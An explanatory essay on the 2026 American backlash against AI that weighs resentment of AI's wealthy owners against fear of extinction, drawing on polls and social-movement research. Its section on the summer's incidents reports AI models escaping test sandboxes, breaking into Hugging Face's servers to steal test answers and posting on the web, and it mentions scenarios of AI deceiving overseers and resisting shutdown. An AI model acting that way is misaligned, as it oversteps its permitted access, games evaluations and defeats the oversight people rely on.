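# Resentment of AI elites, fear of extinction and the public backlash against AI

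## What a backlash against AI is, and the two grievances behind it

Artificial intelligence became unpopular in the United States as its use spread. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from a third in 2024, and that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Over the following months, residents fought the construction of data centres (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs), governors who had welcomed the industry began to restrict it, and a senator proposed banning the most advanced forms of AI. Journalists call this the AI backlash. In the political sense, a backlash is hostile public opinion strong enough to change votes, laws, business plans or behaviour.

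People who study public dislike of AI agree that it exists but disagree about what will turn it into a political force. Some expect it to be elite resentment, which is anger at the people and companies who build and own AI for gaining wealth and power at others' expense and without their consent. Others expect it to be extinction fear, the worry that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Much of the hostility is instead about everyday harms that people can see now or expect soon, such as lost jobs, higher power bills, damage to children and loss of privacy.

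### Opinion, salience and mobilisation

Polls mostly measure opinion, which is what people believe or feel about AI when asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. Mobilisation is acting on an opinion by signing petitions, protesting, donating or voting. Commentators on AI often confuse the three, usually by assuming that if many people hold an opinion, many will act on it.

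Far more people can hold an opinion than treat it as a priority or act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 6% put AI among their top two issues. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals come to join social movements, recounts a 1987 study by the sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, which found that 74% of the Dutch people sampled opposed stationing cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but 4% went to a large demonstration against it. Sympathisers went only if they had contact with the peace movement, believed the march would have some effect, knew others who were going, and had no obstacle such as illness or work. In 1984, Klandermans had already divided organisers' work into consensus mobilisation, which means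 persuading people to support a movement's aims and methods, and action mobilisation, which means getting them to turn up.

People who share a cause often don't act on it, even after a nuclear accident nearby. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, local residents set up a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who shared those goals, 13% took part. Among the rest, the most common reason for not taking part, given by 26%, was that they had not known the group existed.

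A backlash needs all three levels, because a failure at any one of them lets politicians and companies carry on as before. If most people are hostile to AI but vote on the cost of living, a pro-AI senator loses no votes over it. If voters do care about AI but never write, march or switch their vote, the senator has to guess how they feel. Organised activists without wider public agreement can hold large protests, but legislators can usually wait for them to fade.

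Data centres are the clearest case so far of Americans turning opinion into action. By September 2026, polls put opposition to a local data centre above 70%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Local opponents had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both moved to pause or restrict construction. But data centres are unusually easy to act against, because residents can try to stop a particular building at a planning meeting. People who resent the wealth of AI's owners or fear extinction have no obvious equivalent.

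People can change their behaviour without protesting. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 42% of people in Britain deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

### Two grievances, four questions

Elite resentment and extinction fear differ on what the harm is, who is to blame, when it comes and what to do about it.

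| | Elite resentment | Extinction fear |
|---|---|---|
| What do people resent or fear? | A few people gaining wealth and power from AI, without the consent of everyone else | The death of all or nearly all humans |
| Whom do they blame? | The billionaires and companies that own AI, and the politicians close to them | Developers who race to build systems that they may be unable to control |
| When does the harm come? | It has begun and is growing | Later, perhaps within a decade, and with no second chance |
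| What remedy follows? | Taxes on AI wealth, public shares in the profits, limits on corporate power | A pause, a ban or an international treaty |

Resentment is central to the worldview that the writer Jasmine Sun calls AI populism. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Sun defined it as seeing AI as both an ordinary technology and "an elite political project to be resisted". In this view, out-of-touch billionaires manufacture AI and push it on an unwilling public for ends such as layoffs and surveillance. Its adherents object to the social change and to who decides on it, so whether ChatGPT is useful to a given person hardly matters. Sun also observed that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it. Most people now joining the debate bring beliefs and political aims they already held.

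Fear of extinction depends much more on claims about the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes two broad routes to the feared catastrophe. In one, people use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. In the other, an AI system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. Researchers call the second danger loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The worst version involves superintelligence, or AI that far outstrips humans at nearly everything, which might arrive quickly if AI systems begin to improve AI faster than people can follow.

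The proposed responses also divide between the two grievances. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has called for new taxes on wealth and data centres so that Americans share in AI's gains. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has itself suggested a public wealth fund and taxes on the returns from AI. To prevent extinction, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and a former British Treasury minister has called for a multinational treaty. Sanders has also spent more than a year on a national tour called "Fighting Oligarchy", so one politician can hold both grievances, though a person can hold either without the other.

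Two invented voters, Denise and Walt, would both say they are more concerned than excited about AI, but for different reasons. Denise keeps the books for a haulage firm in Ohio. Her employer has bought software that does half of her invoicing, and she expects the money saved to go to people in California who were already rich. Talk of AI killing everyone sounds like advertising to her. Walt is a retired pharmacist in Arizona who has no quarrel with the rich, and his own shares paid for his new roof. He has read that people who build AI systems see a real chance that the systems will kill us all, and he would not have dispensed a drug that carried such a risk.

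Denise and Walt would support different bills. Denise would support one that taxed AI companies' profits and sent every household a yearly cheque. Walt thinks this would miss the point and might do harm, since a cheque that grows with AI profits gives every household a reason to want more AI. He would immediately support a moratorium, a legal halt for a fixed time, on building any system more powerful than today's. Denise would be indifferent to it, because the companies would keep their money and go on selling the software that does her invoicing, now without new competitors. A poll would count both of them as worried about AI, even though each bill would have the support of only one.

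### The turn in opinion since 2021

Long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys cover only one point in time, as Our World in Data points out. One exception comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked US adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which includes a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

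| Year | All adults: more concerned | All adults: more excited | Under 30: more concerned | Ages 50–64: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Concern among all adults rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread that year and leading researchers began to warn publicly about extinction, so the timing is consistent with more than one explanation. The national figure has barely moved since, and after the data-centre fights of early 2026 it was the same as three years before. This suggests that the number of Americans who worry about AI changed less in 2026 than how much that worry matters and what they do about it.

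That reading needs some caution because Pew's question measures which way people lean, not how strongly, so somebody who went from uneasy to furious would give the same answer both times. Semafor reported a recent change on a different question, from Bentley University and Gallup: after two years of improving attitudes, the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Pew's wording also can't separate the two grievances. It asks about AI "in daily life", so Denise and Walt are counted together.

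The flat national figure also combines two opposing shifts that roughly cancel out. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time. The share of them who feel more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has dropped by 12 points since 2023. Figures for age groups rest on smaller samples and vary more, but these shifts are large. Work is one plausible reason young adults have become more concerned, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

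Most of the evidence on these questions is American, and the politics of AI may differ elsewhere. But people outside the United States also worry about AI's effect on work. Seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects and one in five expect it to cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, cites an international survey in which 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. It is much less clear whether this worry has become a backlash in other countries.

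### How extinction and wealth entered the argument

For years the idea that AI might wipe out humanity circulated mainly among AI researchers and on a few internet forums, but in 2023 it reached the front pages. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Meta's leaders did not sign. People then began using AI for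 work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Writers kept making the argument. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) singles out the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which appeared in September 2025. Both describe an AI that grows too powerful and destroys humanity. By April 2026 safety groups were backing videos by online influencers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and that September a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher drew more than 110 million views.

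Over roughly the same period, the public came to associate AI with particular people, who were very rich. WTTW's *Donald Trump, a Populist President, Flanked by Tech Billionaires* (2025) described how technology chiefs who rank among the world's richest men had some of the most exclusive seats at Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. The Intercept (2025) put the combined wealth of four of the men there at a little under $1 trillion, compared with just under $4 trillion for the poorer half of the American population. That December, *Time* magazine made "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year. One cover showed eight of them sitting on a girder, imitating a famous 1930s photograph of workmen eating lunch above New York. Five of the eight had a combined $870 billion, according to estimates cited by PBS (2025). The wealth of Elon Musk, one of the five, passed $1 trillion on 12 June 2026,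 when his rocket company SpaceX joined the stock market, and calls for a wealth tax followed the same day, as Raw Story's *'Dark day': Elon Musk's milestone draws searing rebuke* (2026) reported. In November, Anthropic listed its own shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Smith (2026) wrote in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* that almost all of the employees Anthropic had hired over the previous few years now had tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each.

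Altman and Amodei appear in both histories, since they signed the 2023 statement and run companies that are now targets of the anger. Capital Brief's opinion column *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders spent years telling the public that their product could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei conceded in August 2026 that AI faced a crisis of public trust and said the industry would have to earn that trust back with a breakthrough on the scale of curing cancer.

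## The case that resentment of AI's owners will drive it

Much of the case that resentment of AI elites will drive the backlash starts from an essay Jasmine Sun published on jasmi.news in April 2026, days after a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. The AI populists she described may admit that driverless taxis are a little safer than human drivers, but they find AI's usefulness "immaterial relative to the unwelcome societal change it represents".

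Sun thinks young people are the angriest. They grew up feeling that their opportunities were shrinking and that sports betting and dubious cryptocurrencies were the only ways to get ahead, and now they hear that AI is the reason they can't find a job. She thinks the anti-elite mood of recent American politics is turning into anger at AI billionaires. In May, Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution". They booed so loudly that she turned round to ask what had happened, Fortune (2026) reported. A Gallup survey cited in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) found that the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%. But the graduates may have booed because they feared for their own careers, not because they resented billionaires.

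Sun's reporting from Washington is more direct evidence of who people blame. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she described meeting labour advocates, social conservatives and environmentalists who had only recently begun to work on AI. Unlike AI safety researchers, they cared little about the technical features that might make AI dangerous. They saw AI as one more way for a few rich people to gain control and leave everyone else worse off.

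Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Many people already believe that the economy serves a small, rich group.
2. Members of that group announce that AI will take people's jobs, and build it anyway.
3. Most people have no say in this, either at work or through politics.
4. They use whatever means of resistance are within reach, such as a planning meeting, a graduation ceremony or a local election.
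5. Politicians and established campaign groups notice the anger and attach demands to it.

### Is the anger about AI at all?

People who broadly accept these steps disagree about how much of the anger is about AI. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, gives five causes: the companies' own warnings, the feeling that employers and software firms force people to use AI, data centres, an earlier loss of trust in technology companies, and AI's link with unpopular oligarchs. Only the last is strictly resentment of elites, although the first two are also complaints about how owners and bosses behave. Krugman rejects the idea that the public always reacts this way to new technology. In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. That goodwill had gone by 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the distrust at least partly predates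 it.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, thinks Sun's label obscures this. In *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism*, Merchant (2026) argues that most people see AI as an extension of a system that was already unequal. He doesn't think they have formed a new worldview in which AI is a billionaires' plot, and he would simply call their attitude populism. In a later interview, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) describe AI as a tool that bosses use to weaken workers. On that account, Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, has as much reason to resent the haulage firm that bought the invoicing software as to resent the Californians who sold it.

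If Merchant is right, campaigners against AI can draw on a lot of existing anger. But that anger isn't specifically about AI, and people could easily turn it on landlords or health insurers.

The New Republic explains why offers to share AI's gains haven't calmed people. OpenAI published proposals for a public wealth fund while its president, Greg Brockman, put millions into a political group that opposes state regulation of AI. Microsoft promised to protect communities near its data centres from higher power bills, but set up no independent check on whether it does so. Someone who already distrusts these companies has little reason to believe their offers.

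### Gamson's three conditions

Plenty of people feel wronged and do nothing about it. The sociologist William Gamson (1992), in *Talking Politics*, looked for the beliefs that support collective action and identified three:

- **Injustice:** moral indignation at a harm for which particular people, acting on motives, bear some of the blame.
- **Agency:** the belief that "we" can change the situation by acting together.
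- **Identity:** a sense of who "we" are, usually against a "they" with different interests or values.

Later research broadly supports him. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears combined 182 earlier studies in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*. They found that perceived injustice, identification with a group and a belief that action would work all predicted whether people took part in collective action. Gamson also warned that beliefs are only part of why people don't take part. Their friends, how much taking part demands of them and political opportunity matter too.

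Elite resentment meets the injustice condition unusually well because it has identifiable targets, whereas workers who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble naming who is to blame. On 25 February, Bernie Sanders named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, and said they invest in AI to increase their wealth and power (Congressional Record, 2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he adds a complaint that doesn't depend on job losses. AI companies trained their systems on the work of millions of writers, artists and others, mostly without permission or payment, which he calls theft.

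Agency is patchier, because people who resent AI's owners have a proven way to stop data centres but so far only a proposal for getting a share of the wealth. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members a week after they approved a $6 billion data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. But blocking a data centre leaves its owner just as rich, and there is no planning meeting where Denise can object to invoicing software. Sun points out that when American factories automated in the twentieth century, unions often bargained for higher pay in return. Most white-collar workers today have no union to do this. Sanders wants Congress to create that bargaining power through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the fund would pay money directly to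 the public.

The hardest condition to meet is a shared identity. AI's owners are an obvious target, but the economic historian Joachim Voth doubts that the people who resent them form a group. Wyler (2026), in *What history can teach us about AI backlash*, reports Voth's comparison with the English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830. Those labourers lived in neighbouring parishes, had the same skills and worked for the same employers. Voth asks what an office worker at an insurance company has in common with a programmer who can retrain.

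There are two replies. First, Gamson found that whether an issue divides people along class lines depends on how they interpret it, so organisers can create a shared identity among people whose jobs don't give them one. Populists do this routinely when they speak for "the people". Second, voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, according to voting research that the political economist Andy Hall describes in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. A mechanic whose daughter can't find her first office job may vote with the office workers. But these replies apply better to elections than to strikes or boycotts, because voters who share an enemy can support the same candidate without meeting.

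### Frey on technology and income

In *The Technology Trap*, which Sun quotes at length, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. Enabling technologies let people do new things or do more. The telescope, for example, let astronomers see the moons of Jupiter and put few people out of work. People are more likely to resist replacing technologies, which take over work they already do, as the power loom did to hand-loom weavers.

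The same workers may welcome some machines and fight others. When factories switched to electricity, each worker could produce more and so earn more. Unions fought for a larger share of the gains rather than resisting the machines, according to an LSE review of the book.

AI can help or harm workers, depending on who uses it. It may raise a programmer's output and take an illustrator's commissions. Merchant cites an NBC survey that fits this pattern. People earning over $200,000 a year were one of the few groups with a favourable view of AI, while among those aged 18 to 34 unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones by 44 points.

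Frey's argument raises a problem for Sun's, though. If people resist when their incomes fall, mass anger should follow mass job losses, and those haven't happened. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. AI may already be hurting young workers. In his February speech Sanders cited a Stanford study that found a 16% relative fall in employment for younger workers in exposed jobs such as programming. But Hall notes that unemployment among recent graduates rose above that of other workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The anger has therefore come before most of the harm. The most likely explanation is that people are reacting to losses the companies told them to expect.

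### What executives said about jobs

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He said the industry and government should stop "sugar-coating" this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Musk said that AI and robots "will replace all jobs".

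Sanders could make his case largely by quoting these forecasts. In the Senate he introduced them as the industry's leaders speaking "in their own words" and read them out one after another, and he did much the same in a widely shared video. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, opens his case for a mass employment programme in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) with predictions by Amodei and Bill Gates. Predictions of mass unemployment are more convincing from the people selling the product than from an opponent, who can sound like a crank. Listeners also learn who is causing the harm, and that those people know it. Adrian Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the Greatest Grievance Machine Ever*, thinks technology bosses have become targets as much for giving these warnings and carrying on regardless as for their wealth.

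Krugman thinks executives made these statements for money, to impress investors and scare other businesses into buying AI before their competitors did. Sun is more charitable. She thinks some were speaking honestly to investors and to researchers they hoped to hire, and that their statements later reached everyone else. Which of them is right makes little political difference, because a bookkeeper has no reason to like the person delivering the message, whether it is a sales pitch or a sincere warning.

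By mid-2026 Altman and Amodei had softened their forecasts about jobs. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about white-collar work, and Amodei suggested that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026). The retreat has probably come too late to help much. Recordings of the earlier warnings still exist, so people see the new optimism as what Sun calls flip-flopping. The timing also invites suspicion. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) linked the softer forecasts to the two companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Not everyone has retreated, either. That same month the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each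 other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

### Objections

Americans have disliked billionaires for a long time without doing much about them. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), which holds the resentment view, cites a well-known 2014 study that found that economic elites had substantial influence on American policy and average citizens had little or none. Supporters can answer that resentment of AI's owners has things that resentment of billionaires usually lacks, including local buildings to oppose and admissions from the people it blames. Krugman adds that most of the industry's attempts to defeat its critics with campaign money have failed. That is evidence of political weight, but defeating the industry in elections is much easier than making its owners give up half their shares.

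Hall makes a stronger version of this objection. He distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which he says must include concrete demands for punitive policies. By that standard he saw no backlash in May 2026. In a Fox News poll that let people name the country's most important issue in their own words, at most 1% could have named AI, and state bills on AI and work were modest. He predicts that a real backlash will come if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI for it. He admits that the number is arbitrary, but he chose it because, by recent estimates, such a rise would cost the president's party about two points of the vote, enough to have changed the result in 2024. Sanders's share plan is punitive enough to meet Hall's definition, but one senator's plan is weak evidence of a public demand. Hall's account also fits Frey's better than Sun's does, because in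 Hall's account people get angry only after they lose income.

People also keep using the products. About half of Generation Z use AI daily or weekly, according to the same Gallup research that recorded their growing anger. Krugman replies that much of this use isn't voluntary, because employers require it and Google builds it into search. Sun replies that people do find AI useful but think it's a bad bargain, since faster emails don't make up for a lost career. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test, because it can then explain heavy use as coercion or a bad bargain and light use as resistance.

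Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, raises a doubt about this reasoning, although he ends up leaning towards it. In his article there, *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, he imagines readers telling him that hostility to AI is obviously about inequality, and answers that what makes logical sense has "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment". He then says recent polls suggest to him that AI has become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make the big decisions for their own benefit. But his warning applies to this conclusion too, because what struck him in those polls was how widely the hostility had spread across ages and parties, which doesn't reveal its cause.

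In her interview, Sun half-jokes that a large gold cheque in the post, marked "Trump x OpenAI", would do a lot to win people over. That should work if people mainly resent who owns AI and who profits from it. But she also says that a universal basic income polls very badly because most Americans want to work. If she is right, many of the people she calls populists may care less about how rich Altman is than about whether they will still have a job.

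## The case that fear of extinction will drive it

A share of AI's profits might win over many people who resent its owners, but it would not win over Walt, the retired pharmacist, because nobody can compensate people for their own extinction. Campaigners who warn of extinction think this could make fear a stronger political force than resentment. People who resent AI's owners can bargain over who gains from AI, but someone who believes the next system could kill their family will want companies to stop building it.

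ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, makes the purest version of the argument. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that most political fights set one group's interests against another's, whereas extinction would kill people whatever their wealth or party. They expect the same to be true between countries. They therefore think a campaign for a ban could win with far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Americans spend fighting over abortion. They put their chance of winning on $50 million a year at about 10%, though they admit this is mostly gut feeling.

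ControlAI deliberately campaigns only on extinction risk. A ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so politicians would be tempted by something milder. Miotti and colleagues think politicians will resist only if they believe human survival depends on a ban. They think vague public dislike of AI is not enough and can even do harm.

ControlAI thinks most politicians have never heard the danger explained, while PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, thinks politicians who do understand it still have no reason to act, as Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, a member of the European Parliament agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI tries to build that support by organising people around one demand,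 a pause on advanced AI under a binding treaty. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, also campaigns on the danger, and two of its leaders testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings that ControlAI helped bring about.

The weak point in ControlAI's argument is the claim that everyone has the same interests. Nearly everyone wants to live, but people disagree about how likely AI is to kill them, and a parent hoping that AI will cure a sick child might accept a small risk. Climate change also threatens supporters of both American parties, yet they disagree about it. They had not divided in a similar way over superintelligence by September 2026, when 63% of Republican voters and 72% of Democrats backed a pause and a ban in a poll reported by Common Dreams.

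### From the summer's incidents to September's warnings

Until the summer of 2026, campaigners mostly had to ask people to imagine an AI system escaping human control. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, in an environment meant to contain them. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, which nobody had told them to do. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar break-ins, and Meta disclosed one in August.

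The day after OpenAI's admission, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a law requiring large AI companies to build the means to shut down their systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter that month asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to halt advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules for it.

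Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the following Tuesday, 8 September. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, researching how to train AI models. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

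Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, although he considered the risk from present models low. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned.

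Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before but reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's had passed 150 million views by 10 September. By then Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, had called the risk "scary as hell", and another Republican had asked for a special session of the House on AI. OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety rules. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, found the reaction in Congress broader than after earlier warnings, though Democrats led it and fewer Republicans joined.

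Coxon's post probably sped up and widened a response that had already begun. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". His bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Cruz said it was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Such a law could be useful, but it would fall far short of banning superintelligence and looks like the kind of half-measure ControlAI fears.

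### Why one incident can do more than years of argument

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory in the 1990s, added that such events are fairly rare, that they do harm or reveal the potential for worse, and that the public and officials learn of them at almost the same time. The timing matters because an industry usually has the advantage while an issue is technical and only lobbyists and officials follow it. When everyone learns of an event together, people who want change have fresh evidence and an audience.

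The effect rarely lasts. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that governments act when a problem they recognise, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, and that such moments pass quickly. An accident can make governments recognise a problem overnight, but somebody must already have a proposal. Da Rui and Fournes say this is why they want to build a movement before the next shock.

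Kahn and Forlini reported that AI safety experts had long thought politicians wouldn't act until there was a "Three Mile Island for AI". The break-in at Hugging Face fits much of Birkland's description, since it was sudden, unusual and public. Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, said that until recently people had often dismissed the danger of AI choosing its own actions as science fiction. After July that was much harder. But no member of the public lost a home or a relative in the break-in. Even after the real Three Mile Island accident, few of the residents who sympathised with the local group joined in.

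Earlier incidents had offered similar evidence but had little effect. An AI policy writer lists several in *What Makes a Warning Shot?* In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. In April 2026 it disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages. The writer suspects that the summer's incidents attracted more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance. If so, AI companies have some control over which incidents become focusing events.

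Lichtenberg suggests two other explanations for the reach of Coxon's post. The first is that people were already angry. There was hardly any public hostility to AI when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, but by September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. The second is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, and luck can decide which post sets it off. Both explanations weaken the case that fear of extinction will drive the backlash, because the post's 150 million views may reflect anger about power bills, or luck, as much as any new fear of dying.

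### Fear and the need for a remedy

Health researchers have spent decades testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger in order to change what people do. According to a model by the communication scholar Kim Witte, people who receive one judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out, which Witte calls efficacy. If both the threat and the efficacy seem high, people try to deal with the danger, as a smoker might by buying nicotine patches. If the threat seems high but nothing seems likely to help, they try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

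Witte and Mike Allen combined the existing experiments in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also gave people an effective way to respond, and produced the most defensiveness when it did not. A later analysis, *Appealing to fear*, covered 127 articles and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect, and they worked better when they included a remedy. The analysis did not support the claim that fear without a remedy backfires. A warning about AI that offers no remedy will therefore probably persuade fewer people, but it won't necessarily turn the others against the message.

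Coxon's post warned strongly of the threat but offered little remedy to people outside the industry. He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, but Forlini (2026) complained that he had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. The campaign groups try to raise what Witte calls efficacy by persuading people that they can do something about the threat. ControlAI pairs its warnings with a proposed ban and a tool for writing to lawmakers. Da Rui and Fournes blame part of the inaction on fatalism, the belief that nobody can stop the race, which becomes true if enough people hold it.

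That is harder with AI than with smoking. Most of the research concerns health, where people can usually protect themselves whatever anyone else does. Walt can't protect himself from superintelligence on his own. His letter to Congress helps only if many others write, Congress acts and foreign governments agree to stop too. *Appealing to fear* also found larger effects for actions that people take once than for those they must repeat, so fear may be better at getting people to sign a petition or vote than at keeping them campaigning for years.

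### Distant harms, interested witnesses and idle supporters

Critics of the extinction message often say the danger is too abstract to move people. A technology founder new to the field makes this case in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, comparing PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre. The comparison favours the petition, since signing takes less effort than marching and a town can stop a building but not superintelligence. Still, 300 people is a small turnout for a protest against something said to threaten everyone.

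Campaigners can reply that the danger sounds less distant when researchers give dates within the next few decades, and that the risk of extinction has persuaded politicians without a mass movement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, in sixteen months about three policy staff got 125 British politicians from several parties to sign a statement recognising the risk. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and these politicians were endorsing binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is much easier to support than a ban.

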